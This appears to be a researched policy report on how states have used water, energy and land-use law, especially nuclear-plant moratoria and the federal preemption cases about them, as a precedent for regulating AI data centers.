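Water law probably can't stop a data center unless the developer insists on evaporative cooling at a dry site. Water scarcity and the laws that manage it have not kept the industry away. According to the Water Foundation, two-thirds of new data center construction since 2022 has been in areas that already had high water stress. Project Jupiter, one of the country's largest data centers, is under construction in the desert of southern New Mexico despite farmers' worries about water (Michigan Public's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves* (2026)).

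Dry cooling is cheap for a company that can afford frontier AI. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* cites a California case in which a switch to dry cooling saved 3.4 million gallons of water a month and raised total costs by 0.7 percent. If dry cooling made a gigawatt campus use 10 percent more electricity, the power bill estimated earlier would rise by about $53 million a year, well under 1 percent of the campus's yearly cost.

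If a campus's grid connection cannot supply the extra electricity, the developer would have to run fewer chips on hot days to leave enough power for cooling. On the earlier estimate of $8 billion a year for chips and buildings, leaving 1 percent of computing capacity idle all year wastes about $80 million. A water limit therefore has a larger effect in a state where power is also scarce. Even there, it would reduce a campus's output only slightly, and a developer could avoid much of the loss by using chips that tolerate warmer water.

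Water officials also have little legal basis to consider what a data center computes. They can ask how much water it needs, where the water comes from and who else depends on it. If a dry-cooled campus needs only 60 acre-feet a year and can get that water without harming its neighbors, a state will struggle to justify refusing it under ordinary water law, whatever AI model is trained there.

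## What did the courts decide about state power over nuclear plants?

States may refuse a new nuclear plant because it would cost too much or because they don't need the power, but they may not regulate radiation safety, which Congress assigned to a federal agency. Since 1971, courts have repeatedly had to decide whether a state was really acting on economic grounds or regulating safety, sometimes by reading what legislators said before they voted. These cases are the closest precedent for a state that can no longer regulate AI safety and turns to energy and land-use law instead.

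### How Congress divided authority

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of licensing reactors. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now licenses them.

The act does not expressly forbid states from refusing reactors, and it has two savings clauses that preserve state powers. Section 271, part of the original law, protects state authority over the "generation, sale, or transmission of electric power" from licensed plants. The second clause is in Section 274, which Congress added in 1959. That section lets federal regulators hand a state control of some less dangerous nuclear materials by agreement, but the NRC must keep control of how companies build and operate reactors and dispose of the more hazardous material. Section 274(k) preserves state power to "regulate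 activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". Much of the later litigation comes from those words, because they make a state law's validity depend on its purpose.

The NRC does not decide whether a region needs a plant or whether the plant makes economic sense. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), Justice Byron White reasoned that Congress was unlikely to have left those questions to no one, so it must have meant the states to keep answering them. He listed need, plant type, land use and electricity rates as state matters.

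Congress has changed the limits of state power several times. In 1965 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 271 let a California town block a power line that the AEC needed for its own work. Congress amended the section the same year so that it gave states and towns no power over the commission's activities. But in 1977 Congress let states regulate radioactive air pollution from nuclear plants.

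### Minnesota's radiation limits

When Northern States Power was building its Monticello plant in Minnesota, the state's pollution agency gave it a permit with much stricter limits on radioactive releases than the Atomic Energy Commission's. The company could have met both by following the stricter limits. It sued instead, and in *Northern States Power v. Minnesota* (1971) a federal appeals court ruled that Minnesota could not set such limits at all.

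The court relied on the "pervasiveness" of federal regulation, as Heflin notes. The judges also worried that an overprotective state could stifle an industry Congress wanted to develop. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1972 without an opinion, which endorsed the result but not necessarily the reasoning.

### California's moratorium

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years. In the 1970s utilities kept it in pools of water beside their reactors while they waited for the federal government to find a permanent site. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that federal officials had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of the waste. Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued. The Justice Department supported the utilities, and about 30 other states supported California.

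The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the moratorium without making the utilities wait for the state to refuse a plant. A new plant took 12 to 14 years of advance planning, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million before it notified the state of a proposal. The Court declined to review a companion rule on temporary storage space, because the state would apply that rule plant by plant and might never refuse one.

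The utilities mainly argued that the moratorium was a safety law and so fell within the field reserved for federal regulation. California replied that its concern was economic. A committee of its legislature had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". If the storage pools filled up, a utility might have to shut down its reactors or pay unpredictable sums for more storage. The moratorium left the safety of any disposal method to federal officials and depended only on whether they had approved one.

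The utilities gave four reasons to doubt this account, and White rejected each of them:

- The law did not ask what the approved disposal method would cost. White replied that nobody could estimate the cost until federal officials had chosen a method.
- California had not stopped its utilities from building nuclear plants in other states. White saw no sign that they planned to.
- Another state agency already judged whether individual plants were economical. White thought the legislature could make one decision for all of them, since the waste problem did not vary from plant to plant.
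- The legislature had passed the moratorium as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that openly cited harm to people and land. Voters had rejected that measure, and White wrote that it could not taint a different law.

White admitted that the evidence of California's intent was ambiguous, but gave two reasons for not looking further. Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, so one member's motive is weak evidence of the others'. The search would also have been pointless, because California could still have stopped each new plant by refusing, on economic grounds, the certificate it needed. If a state abused that power, Congress could take it away. A state with no other lawful way to get the same result cannot rely on the second reason, which limits how far the ruling reaches.

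The utilities also argued that the moratorium conflicted with the NRC's decision to keep licensing reactors while the waste problem remained unsolved. The Court answered that the NRC had found continued licensing safe but had not found it economically wise, and that no NRC decision could force a utility to build. Congress had passed a nuclear waste law in December 1982, a few months before the ruling. The Senate's version would have declared that an approved disposal method existed for legal purposes, which would have ended California's moratorium. The House removed this declaration to avoid preempting state law, and the Court refused to interpret the law as if it still included that language.

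Finally, the utilities argued that California was obstructing Congress's goal of promoting nuclear power. White agreed that promotion was still a main purpose of the act, but not "at all costs". Congress had left the states enough authority for nuclear power to be "slowed or even stopped for economic reasons". White contrasted this with hydroelectric dams, for which Congress had put a federal agency in charge of comprehensive planning. The Court had therefore held in *First Iowa Hydro-Electric Cooperative v. FPC* (1946) that a dam did not need Iowa's permit, but the NRC has no such planning role for power plants.

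California won because the Court accepted that its moratorium had an economic purpose. White wrote that a moratorium grounded in safety would fall within the field reserved for federal regulation. It would also contradict the NRC's judgment that construction could go ahead, and it would be "in the teeth of" Congress's aim to make nuclear technology safe enough for wide use. A state also could not regulate how a company builds or operates a reactor, even for reasons unrelated to safety.

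### Justice Blackmun's alternative

All nine justices voted for California, but Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, thought the state's motive should not matter. In Blackmun's view, Congress had taken over decisions about how to build and run a reactor safely but left states to decide whether to build one.

Blackmun rejected White's three objections to a safety-based moratorium. First, he argued that the federal field was narrower than White supposed, because nothing in the act required states to ignore the special dangers of nuclear plants when choosing among energy sources. The NRC does not weigh those dangers against the risks and costs of other sources, so if states could not do so either, the choice would be left to the utility that wanted the plant. Second, a ban would not contradict the NRC, which had allowed construction but not ordered it. Third, Congress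 had wanted to make nuclear power available, not to impose it on every state, so "a State may decline that option for any reason", including fear of a meltdown.

Blackmun also pointed out that White's remarks about safety-based moratoria were unnecessary to the decision, since the Court had found that California's purpose was economic. Later courts are not strictly bound by such remarks, called dicta, but lower courts have followed White's.

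Blackmun's rule would be easier to apply, because judges would not have to guess at motives. It also fits the text of Section 271, which protects state power over electricity generation without mentioning purpose. But it would let a state reject as unsafe a technology that the responsible federal agency had just found safe. That is a flaw if Congress wanted the agency to settle the safety question for the whole country, but not if Congress wanted it only to set a minimum standard for companies that choose to build.

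### Damages suits and the effect test

Karen Silkwood worked at a Kerr-McGee plutonium fuel plant in Oklahoma. After plutonium from the plant contaminated her and her apartment, a jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that punitive damages are meant to change a company's conduct, so the award amounted to state safety regulation.

In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held by 5 votes to 4 that federal law did not bar the award. When Congress created a compensation scheme for nuclear accidents, it had assumed that injured people could still use state remedies. The majority admitted that this was in tension with exclusive federal control of safety, but concluded that Congress had chosen to accept that tension.

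In *English v. General Electric* (1990), Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, sued her employer for emotional distress after she complained about safety violations and lost her job. The Court unanimously let the claim go ahead. It said that preemption still depended on a state law's purpose, but also on its actual effect. Even a law not aimed at radiation safety is preempted if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on the radiation safety decisions of people who build or run nuclear facilities. The threat of whistleblower lawsuits might influence those decisions, but the Court thought the influence was too weak and indirect for federal law to preempt the claim.

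The effect test can defeat laws that have nothing to do with energy policy. In *Holtec International v. State of New York*, federal judge Karas (2025) collected several examples. In one, a court refused to apply Minnesota's disability law to a nuclear plant that had restricted a worker because it believed he had an alcohol problem. Federal rules required the plant to ensure that people with free access to its protected areas were trustworthy, and the state law could have punished it for doing so.

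Vermont required the owner of its only nuclear plant to pay into a clean energy fund as a condition of building dry storage for spent fuel. In 2012 a federal appeals court reasoned that the payment could easily deter a company from building storage that federal policy encouraged, and so could directly and substantially affect safety decisions. The payment had nothing to do with radiation, so a state can't assume that a condition is safe from preemption just because it requires only money.

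### Utah, Washington and Vermont: courts look behind the stated reason

In the 1990s a group of utilities arranged to store spent fuel on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians in Utah. The state responded with its own licensing rules for nuclear waste storage and required counties to address the waste's storage and transport in their land-use plans. A federal appeals court struck down these laws in *Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians v. Nielson* (2004).

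The case was easy because Utah's own statute cited the effects of nuclear waste on citizens' health and welfare, and the state offered no evidence of any other purpose. Land use is traditionally a state matter, but the court struck down the planning rules because it found a safety purpose behind them. Heflin infers from the decision that, in the six western and plains states this court covers, the state must show that it had a reason other than safety.

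Washington State lost a similar case over Hanford, a federal site that holds more than 53 million gallons of waste from nuclear weapons production. In 2004, the state's voters approved a law that stopped the site from taking more waste until the federal government cleaned up existing contamination. In *United States v. Manning* (2008), another appeals court found that the law had a safety purpose and directly affected federal decisions about nuclear waste. The court relied heavily on the law's statement of policy and its structure, so it did not need to determine what voters had intended.

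Vermont's legislators were more careful about what they wrote into their statutes. The federal license for the Vermont Yankee plant was due to expire on March 21, 2012, and the NRC extended it by 20 years. But Vermont had passed two statutes barring the plant from operating past the original expiration date without the legislature's approval. The state said it wanted cheaper and more varied sources of electricity.

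In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), a federal appeals court agreed that these aims were lawful but did not believe they explained the statutes. The plant supplied only about a third of Vermont's power, and the state could already tell its utilities to buy renewable energy elsewhere. The plant also sold its electricity on an open wholesale market, where utilities were free to choose a cheaper seller. Vermont said it feared having to pay to dismantle the plant, but the NRC already required owners to set money aside for that.

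The legislative record hurt the state's case even more. Karas quotes one remark from it, "let's find another word for safety", and another in which the speaker said that "only the feds are allowed to think of safety issues" and that "we carefully don't use that word here". The appeals court found that the people responsible for the statutes, not just a few members, had consistently worried about radiation and had tried to build a misleading record that would satisfy the Supreme Court's test in the California case. The judges warned that without some check on stated purposes, a legislature could defeat almost any federal law by stating a different goal in a published report.

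The Supreme Court had refused to probe California's motives 30 years earlier, but California had barred plants that nobody had built yet, and it could have stopped them lawfully in other ways. Vermont was trying to close a working plant that had a federal license to keep running, and the state's economic arguments did not fit the facts. Entergy soon announced that it would close Vermont Yankee anyway because cheap natural gas had pushed down electricity prices. The reactor shut down in December 2014.

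### Virginia's uranium ban

The largest known uranium deposit in the United States lies under Coles Hill, Virginia. A company that wanted to mine it would dig up the ore, mill it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and store the radioactive leftovers, known as tailings. The Atomic Energy Act covers milling and tailings but leaves uranium mining on private land to the states. Virginia banned uranium mining in the 1980s.

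Virginia Uranium, which held rights to the deposit, argued that the state's real aim in banning mining was to prevent milling and tailings, whose radiation hazards only the federal government may regulate. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld the ban by 6 votes to 3, but no opinion won a majority. The justices disagreed about when a court should examine a state's motive.

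| Opinion | Joined by | Would it uphold the ban? | When should a court examine the state's motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch (lead opinion) | Thomas, Kavanaugh | Yes | Never when the state regulates an activity outside federal control, and perhaps only when a law comes close to core federal powers |
| Ginsburg (concurrence) | Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | Not for mining, but sometimes when the federal government closely regulates the activity for nuclear safety |
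| Roberts (dissent) | Breyer, Alito | No | Also when a state regulates an activity it controls in order to regulate one it does not |

Justice Neil Gorsuch gave practical reasons for not examining legislators' motives. Legislators compromise, and the text they agree on is the only thing they all enacted. If judges relied on hidden intentions, they might uphold a law in one state and strike down an identical law in another. Gorsuch added that the 1983 decision on California's moratorium may have given state motives more weight than the act allows.

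Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg voted with Gorsuch but did not join this part of his opinion. She thought it was enough that Virginia had regulated mining, which is a state matter. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that states may regulate the safety of mining, but complained that Gorsuch was refuting an argument nobody had made. Roberts wrote that the dispute was over whether a state could use its power over mining to indirectly control milling and tailings. He thought it could not, and that a court therefore had to ask about the state's purpose.

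Six justices thus declined to look for a pretext when the state regulated something that federal law did not cover. But a different group of six accepted that motive can matter when a state regulates an activity that the federal government closely controls for safety. Ginsburg and the justices who joined her opinion cast the deciding votes on both points.

### New York's Hudson River law

The Indian Point nuclear plant stands on the Hudson River north of New York City. Its last reactor closed in 2021, and Holtec, the company dismantling the plant, planned to release treated water into the river. The water would still contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, which is impractical to remove. According to figures that both sides used in court, releases from the plant exposed the public to about a thousandth of the federal radiation limit.

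In February 2023, State Senator Peter Harckham introduced a bill to ban radioactive discharges into any of the state's waters, citing risks to health and property values. In May, Harckham and Assembly Member Dana Levenberg introduced a narrower bill about the Hudson River. In their supporting memos, they cited only economic harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the narrower bill that August. The law forbids anyone dismantling a nuclear plant from discharging "any radiological substance" into the river, and its findings concern real estate and economic development.

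Holtec sued, and on September 24, 2025, Karas ruled in its favor, using a two-part test from an earlier Minnesota case. Under the first part, federal law displaces a state law that regulates one of the core activities Section 274 reserves to the NRC if the state acted for the purpose of nuclear safety. Under the second, federal law displaces any state law that directly and substantially affects safety decisions, regardless of what it regulates or why the state passed it.

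Karas found that the New York law regulated a core activity, because disposing of this water required compliance with an NRC license. That allowed him to examine the state's purpose, which he called "a close call". The sponsors had repeatedly said the bill was about the local economy. They had also admitted that the economic harm would come from public fear of radiation, but Karas did not think this made their purpose unlawful. He declined to hold Harckham's first bill against the state, just as the Supreme Court had declined to hold Proposition 15 against California. He thought New York's legislators had tried to follow the California decision, while Vermont's had tried to hide what they were doing.

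That distinction is narrow. Harckham changed his reasons within three months but kept the same target, and a less sympathetic judge could have read the new memos as restating safety concerns. The ruling still offers some reassurance to legislators who take legal advice before they speak, because knowing about preemption and writing a law to avoid it does not prove bad faith.

New York lost on the question of its law's effect. The state argued that the law could not affect safety because the releases and all the alternatives were safe. Karas replied that the test concerns the operator's decisions about safety, not how safe the outcome is. The law took away a disposal method that federal regulators accepted, so Holtec would have to find another, such as evaporating the water or mixing it with clay and trucking it away, and then check that the new method met NRC rules. This effect on Holtec's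 decisions was enough, and the company did not have to show that the alternatives were more dangerous.

This is a broad reading of the effect test, since almost any state ban on a method the NRC allows for handling radioactive material would make an operator choose another method. The reading is also hard to reconcile with *Silkwood*, because a $10 million award also influences that kind of decision. The best explanation is probably that Congress meant to keep damages suits but never showed a similar wish to keep state discharge bans.

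New York appealed in October 2025 (Goldberg, 2025, *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*) to the court that had ruled against Vermont. The court must decide whether a state can ban a discharge that complies with an NRC license (Averbach, 2026, *Why Nuclear Licensees Must Watch 2nd Circ.'s Holtec Review*). In June 2026, Engineering News-Record's *Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict* reported that oral argument was expected soon. No decision was publicly known by early December.

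Massachusetts has had more success against the same company. Holtec also wants to release treated water from the closed Pilgrim plant into Cape Cod Bay. The state refused under a law that protects the bay from commercial and municipal waste in general, not just radioactive waste. A hearing officer at the state's environmental agency considered federal preemption and still recommended upholding the refusal (MassDEP, 2025). Holtec lost its appeal in September 2026 (Barnes, 2026, *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water*).

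A general pollution law is better evidence of an ordinary purpose than a law written for a single nuclear plant. But the law's generality would not help Massachusetts if a federal court applied Karas's view of effect, because Holtec would still lose a disposal method. Federal judges do not have to follow a state hearing officer's view of preemption.

### The rule today and its gaps

A state law about nuclear power is invalid if its main purpose is radiation safety, or if it directly and substantially affects the safety decisions of people who build or run nuclear facilities. Within those limits, a state may refuse new plants because of cost, need or reliability. Courts are likely to accept a state's economic reason if it fits the facts and the state could lawfully have reached the same result another way.

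The courts have not settled how closely judges should look for a motive other than the one a state gives. Heflin concludes that *Virginia Uranium* set no binding precedent, which leaves the 1983 California decision controlling. Karas draws a narrow rule from *Virginia Uranium*, that judges may examine a state's purpose when it regulates a core federal activity. If a future majority adopted Gorsuch's approach, a state could regulate an activity the Atomic Energy Act does not cover, even as an open pretext for controlling one it does. Ginsburg and Breyer have left the Court since 2019, so the vote in that case is a poor guide to how the Court would rule now.

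Courts also differ on who must prove a state law's purpose. Utah lost partly because it offered no evidence of a reason other than safety. New York won on the question of purpose because the record did not convince Judge Karas that the law's main purpose was unlawful, which in effect put the burden of proof on Holtec. Few state laws have only one purpose, so that burden could decide a close case.

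Opinions also conflict over state laws that directly regulate how a reactor runs. In 1983 White wrote that federal law displaces these laws even if the state has no safety purpose. The test that Karas used would leave them in force unless they have such a purpose or a large enough effect on safety decisions. The Supreme Court has not said which is right. It has also never had to decide Blackmun's question of whether a state that openly fears an accident may refuse to have a nuclear plant.

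## What did the state nuclear moratoria achieve?

The state moratoria on nuclear power probably prevented few plants, because utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before most of the laws passed. New York stopped a finished plant, at Shoreham on Long Island, without a moratorium. State and county officials refused to help plan for an accident, and the delay left the plant's owner dependent on the state, which controlled electricity rates.

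### California's 1976 laws

In 1976 California had three nuclear plants operating, four under construction and 24 planned, according to *Special Report*, a newspaper article from that year's election campaign. Opponents of nuclear power had put Proposition 15 on the June ballot. It would have made nuclear plants a permitted land use only if the federal limit on compensation for an accident, then $560 million, no longer applied and two-thirds of the legislature found that reactor safety systems and waste storage worked.

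*Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, suggests that the initiative's drafters used land-use language to make the most of the state's police power. But the initiative's conditions plainly concerned radiation safety, and they covered existing plants. According to the official summary, *Nuclear Power Plants*, those plants would have had to cut their output to 60 percent after a year if the compensation limit remained. After five years, they would have had to make further cuts every year unless the legislature was satisfied about safety.

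Utilities and reactor manufacturers had $7 million to fight Proposition 15, while its supporters had about $1 million. On June 2, six days before the vote, the legislature enacted three milder laws. One was the moratorium tied to waste disposal that the Supreme Court later upheld. Another set a similar condition for reprocessing, which recovers usable fuel from spent fuel, and the third ordered a study of building reactors underground. All three exempted existing plants and those well under construction, and they would take effect only if Proposition 15 failed.

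Proposition 15 failed, with 67.5 percent of voters against it. *California's Proposition 15*, an analysis by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, concluded that voters found the measure too drastic. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* suggested that the milder laws may have swayed undecided voters against it. If so, the moratorium helped save the plants that utilities had already paid for.

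### How other states followed

Since the 1970s, 16 states have restricted new reactors, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024). The conditions in the table mostly come from Lovell's *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a survey for Wisconsin legislators. The last column draws partly on DSIRE's April 2026 list, *Nuclear Energy Restrictions*.

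| State | Year | Condition for a new plant | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 1973 | Approved method of waste disposal | Repealed 2026 |
| Rhode Island | 1974 | Legislative approval | In force |
| Vermont | 1975 | Legislative approval | In force |
| California | 1976 | Federally approved waste technology, then legislative review | In force |
| Hawaii | 1978 | Two-thirds vote of the legislature | In force |
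| Montana | 1978 | Waste and safety findings, then a popular vote | Repealed 2021 |
| Connecticut | 1979 | Federally approved waste technology | Eased 2022 and 2025 |
| Oregon | 1980 | Licensed waste site and a popular vote | In force |
| Massachusetts | 1982 | Working waste site, other findings and a popular vote | In force |
| Wisconsin | 1983–84 | Waste site and proof of savings for ratepayers | Repealed 2016 |
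| Kentucky | 1984 | Federally approved waste technology | Repealed 2017 |
| New York | 1986 | Ban on Long Island only | In force |
| Illinois | 1987 | Federally approved waste technology or legislative approval | Eased 2023, repealed 2026 |
| Maine | By 1987 | Working waste site and a popular vote | In force |
| Minnesota | 1994 | None, a complete ban | In force |
| West Virginia | 1996 | Waste site open for two years and proof that the plant is economical | Repealed 2022 |

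At least six of these laws are older than the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, although news reports, including one in Insurance Journal, often trace the laws to that accident.

Some moratoria would probably not have survived a court challenge. Montana required proof that radioactive material had "no reasonable chance" of escaping and that all safety systems worked, which is hard to describe as an economic test. The law still lasted more than 40 years, apparently because no company wanted to build a reactor there enough to sue.

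### Did the laws stop any reactors?

Reactor orders began to collapse nationwide before California acted. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, and they placed their last order for three decades in 1978. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. At least nine of the 16 state laws came after the last order, so they banned new reactors at a time when no utility was trying to buy one.

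Utilities had several reasons to stop ordering reactors. Electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis but grew by only 2 to 3 percent a year over the next decade, so many planned plants were no longer needed. Construction also took longer and cost far more than expected. The cost of Diablo Canyon in California rose from about $320 million to more than $5 billion. High interest rates made every year of delay more expensive, and the rate banks charged their best customers passed 20 percent in 1980. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island brought new safety requirements and more public opposition, but it cannot explain the collapse in orders, which had started five years earlier.

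States without moratoria fared little better. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, cancelled eight reactors in Tennessee and Mississippi between 1982 and 1984. A group of public utilities in Washington State abandoned two half-built reactors and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Nationwide, utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors. In 2012 the NRC approved construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978, in Georgia and South Carolina. The Georgia pair cost more than $30 billion and opened about seven years late. The South Carolina owners abandoned their project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

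The best evidence that a moratorium mattered comes from California. The federal trial court that heard the utilities' challenge found that the state's laws made further investment in nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk", as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1983. It also found that the utilities would revive their plans if the laws were struck down. But the utilities had to show that the laws were hurting them in order to sue, and saying they would build plants did not commit them to doing so.

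San Diego Gas & Electric had a more definite plan for a plant called Sundesert, near the Arizona border. It dropped the project in 1978 after legislators refused to exempt the plant from the moratorium. Sundesert is probably the clearest case of a moratorium stopping a plant, although the company was also struggling to finance it. Californians could still use nuclear power made elsewhere. California utilities own more than a quarter of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, and some of them bought their shares after 1976.

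Rules about who pays for a plant may have had more effect than the bans. In 1976 Missouri voters barred utilities from charging customers for plants still under construction, and in 1981 the state's largest utility cancelled a reactor partly because it could not finance the project. Lovell describes similar rules, such as New York's, which stops a utility that owns a nuclear plant from recovering its costs if the plant never produces power. These rules did not mention safety and left the utility free to build at its own risk.

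No study appears to isolate the effect of the moratoria. Doing so would be hard because reactor orders ended nationwide soon after the first laws passed, leaving little difference between states to measure. A 2022 study by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, estimated that California's limits could cost the state up to $12 billion in investment between 2020 and 2040, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California* (2025). That investment would occur only if developers were willing to build reactors at their actual cost.

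### How New York stopped Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced a nuclear plant in the 1960s that it expected to cost less than $100 million. It started building at Shoreham, about 60 miles east of Manhattan, in 1973 and had nearly finished ten years later. By then the NRC didn't let a reactor run at full power without an emergency plan for everyone within about ten miles. Such plans usually depend on local police, roads and schools.

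In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, decided that people could not evacuate the area safely. Long Island is narrow, and people east of the plant would have had to drive toward it to get away. The county refused to join any emergency plan, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported it. LILCO wrote a plan for its own employees to direct traffic and manage the evacuation, but in 1985 a state court ruled that a private company had no authority to do this under New York law.

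Federal courts accepted the county's refusal to help because no federal law required a county to take part, but they did not let the county interfere with LILCO's own preparations. In 1986, a federal judge blocked a county ordinance that made it a crime to rehearse the county's role in an evacuation without permission. The Supreme Court later turned part of this distinction into a general rule. In *New York v. United States* (1992), a case about radioactive waste, it held that Congress cannot order a state to carry out a federal program.

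The federal government found a way around the refusal. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could assume officials would do their best in a real emergency, even if they had refused to plan for one. The next year, President Reagan ordered federal agencies to step in where states would not plan. In April 1989 the NRC gave Shoreham a full-power license.

The license came too late, because LILCO had agreed two months earlier to sell the plant to the state for $1. At 10 percent interest, an idle $5 billion plant would cost its owner $500 million a year. State regulators decided how much of that cost LILCO could recover from its customers, and in 1986 the legislature had created a public authority that could take over the company. LILCO agreed to close Shoreham, and in return the state let it recover most of its investment through rate increases of about 5 percent a year. The reactor had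 run only in low-power tests and never sold electricity commercially.

Long Island's customers thus paid for most of a $5.5 billion plant that they never used. The refusal to plan caused only part of that cost. State regulators had found that LILCO wasted about $1.4 billion through poor management, and customers would have paid high rates even if the plant had opened. But without the dispute, they would have received electricity for their money. When the public authority acquired LILCO's grid in 1998, it also took on about $7 billion of debt, much of it from Shoreham.

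A neighboring state's refusal to join emergency planning helped delay the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire but did not stop it. Part of the plant's emergency zone was in Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, would not take part in the planning. New Hampshire supported the plant, which was finished in 1986. Its main owner went bankrupt in 1988, partly because New Hampshire did not let it charge customers for a plant that was not yet operating. The NRC licensed Seabrook in 1990 under the rule it had changed in 1987, and the plant is still running.

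New York succeeded because it controlled local emergency services and permission to raise rates, neither of which LILCO could get elsewhere. Vermont's legislators had similar fears, but their attempt to close a working reactor by statute failed in court. In Sacramento, voters closed the Rancho Seco reactor in 1989 without a fight over federal power, because the local public utility owned it and could stop running it.

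### Did the states make nuclear power safer?

The moratoria did not change how any existing reactor worked. The largest safety improvements came after the Three Mile Island accident, when the NRC demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans, and the industry set up its own inspection body. Two more reactors opened in Illinois in 1988, a year after the state passed its moratorium, and it still has more reactors than any other state.

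A state that prevented a new plant avoided the risk of an accident there, but its residents might have faced other risks instead. Long Island, for example, relied heavily on oil and gas, and air pollution from those fuels also kills people. Where electricity demand had fallen so far that nobody needed the plant, cancelling it probably had little effect on health.

New York's refusal to cooperate on emergency planning for the Shoreham nuclear plant may have weakened a federal safeguard. The NRC had wanted state and local officials to commit to an emergency plan in advance, but it relaxed that expectation because New York and Massachusetts would not cooperate. For some later plans, planners could therefore assume what officials would do without their advance commitment.

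### Why California's condition lasted 50 years

California's moratorium sounded temporary in 1976, but the state could not by itself meet the condition for lifting it, so a decision about its power plants came to depend on politics in Washington and Nevada. President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977. In 1982 Congress promised that the federal government would start taking spent fuel by 1998, and in 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. Nevada fought the project for decades, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010.

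California's energy commission has never found that an approved disposal technology exists, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). The economic danger that motivated the law has shrunk because utilities have, since the 1980s, moved older fuel from their storage pools into dry steel and concrete casks. They have also won more than $10 billion from the federal government for its failure to collect the fuel. Opponents of new plants reply that nobody can know the full cost of nuclear power until the waste has a permanent disposal site. The statute requires the commission's finding whether or not storage still threatens to close reactors, so its condition remained unmet.

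California's law also lasted because keeping it required no vote, while repeal needed a majority in both houses. Repeal bills failed repeatedly from 2008 onward. New Jersey had a similar problem and solved it by changing the condition for approving new plants. Its 2026 law lets the state approve a plant with safe waste storage that complies with NRC rules, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*, so plants don't have to wait for permanent disposal. New York's data center pause carries less risk of lasting indefinitely than California's law did, because it depends on a study that a state agency controls.

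### Repeals and the demand from data centers

Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed their restrictions between 2016 and early 2022, before the boom in generative AI. These states wanted low-carbon power and new jobs near closing coal plants. Data centers therefore cannot explain the start of the trend, but they help explain why it spread to large Democratic states. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) describes governors trying to keep up with electricity demand, much of it from data centers, while federal support for renewable energy declines. Barry Rabe, a political scientist whom Tomich interviewed, adds that billions of dollars in federal support for nuclear power also attract the governors.

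Governor Pritzker of Illinois reversed his position on large reactors. In August 2023 he vetoed a bill to allow them, warning that their cost would lead to bailouts at ratepayers' expense. Later that year he signed a law allowing reactors of up to 300 megawatts. On January 8, 2026, he signed a full repeal of the moratorium, which took effect on June 1, according to Nuclear News' *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026). The repeal was part of a wider energy package that Dougherty linked to warnings of power shortages.

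New Jersey lifted its ban in April 2026 and in July began an effort to add more than a gigawatt of nuclear power. In New York, Governor Hochul wants 5 gigawatts by 2040, though she paused permits for the data centers that would use some of it. State Senator Kevin Parker, a member of her party, planned to propose a two-year moratorium on nuclear projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

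California has moved more slowly. Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced a bill in 2026 to exempt reactor designs that the federal government has licensed since 2005 from the moratorium, but amendments replaced the exemption with a study. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, and the study is due by January 1, 2028, according to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026). The law also lets state agencies consider nuclear power in their long-term plans. Calderon said the agencies had left nuclear power out of their 2021 modeling of a carbon-free grid because of the moratorium, which therefore limited what the state knew about its options as well as what companies could build.

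Repealing California's moratorium might not bring new reactors to the state. Ralph Cavanagh, an environmental lawyer who helped negotiate an earlier plan to close Diablo Canyon, told Insurance Journal that no utility or independent power company there had "the slightest interest" in more reactors at current costs. None of the four states that repealed their moratoria by 2022 has a new reactor in operation. In April 2026, nine years after its repeal, Kentucky created a program to prepare sites for the state's first nuclear plant.

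## Would a data center law aimed at AI safety survive in court?

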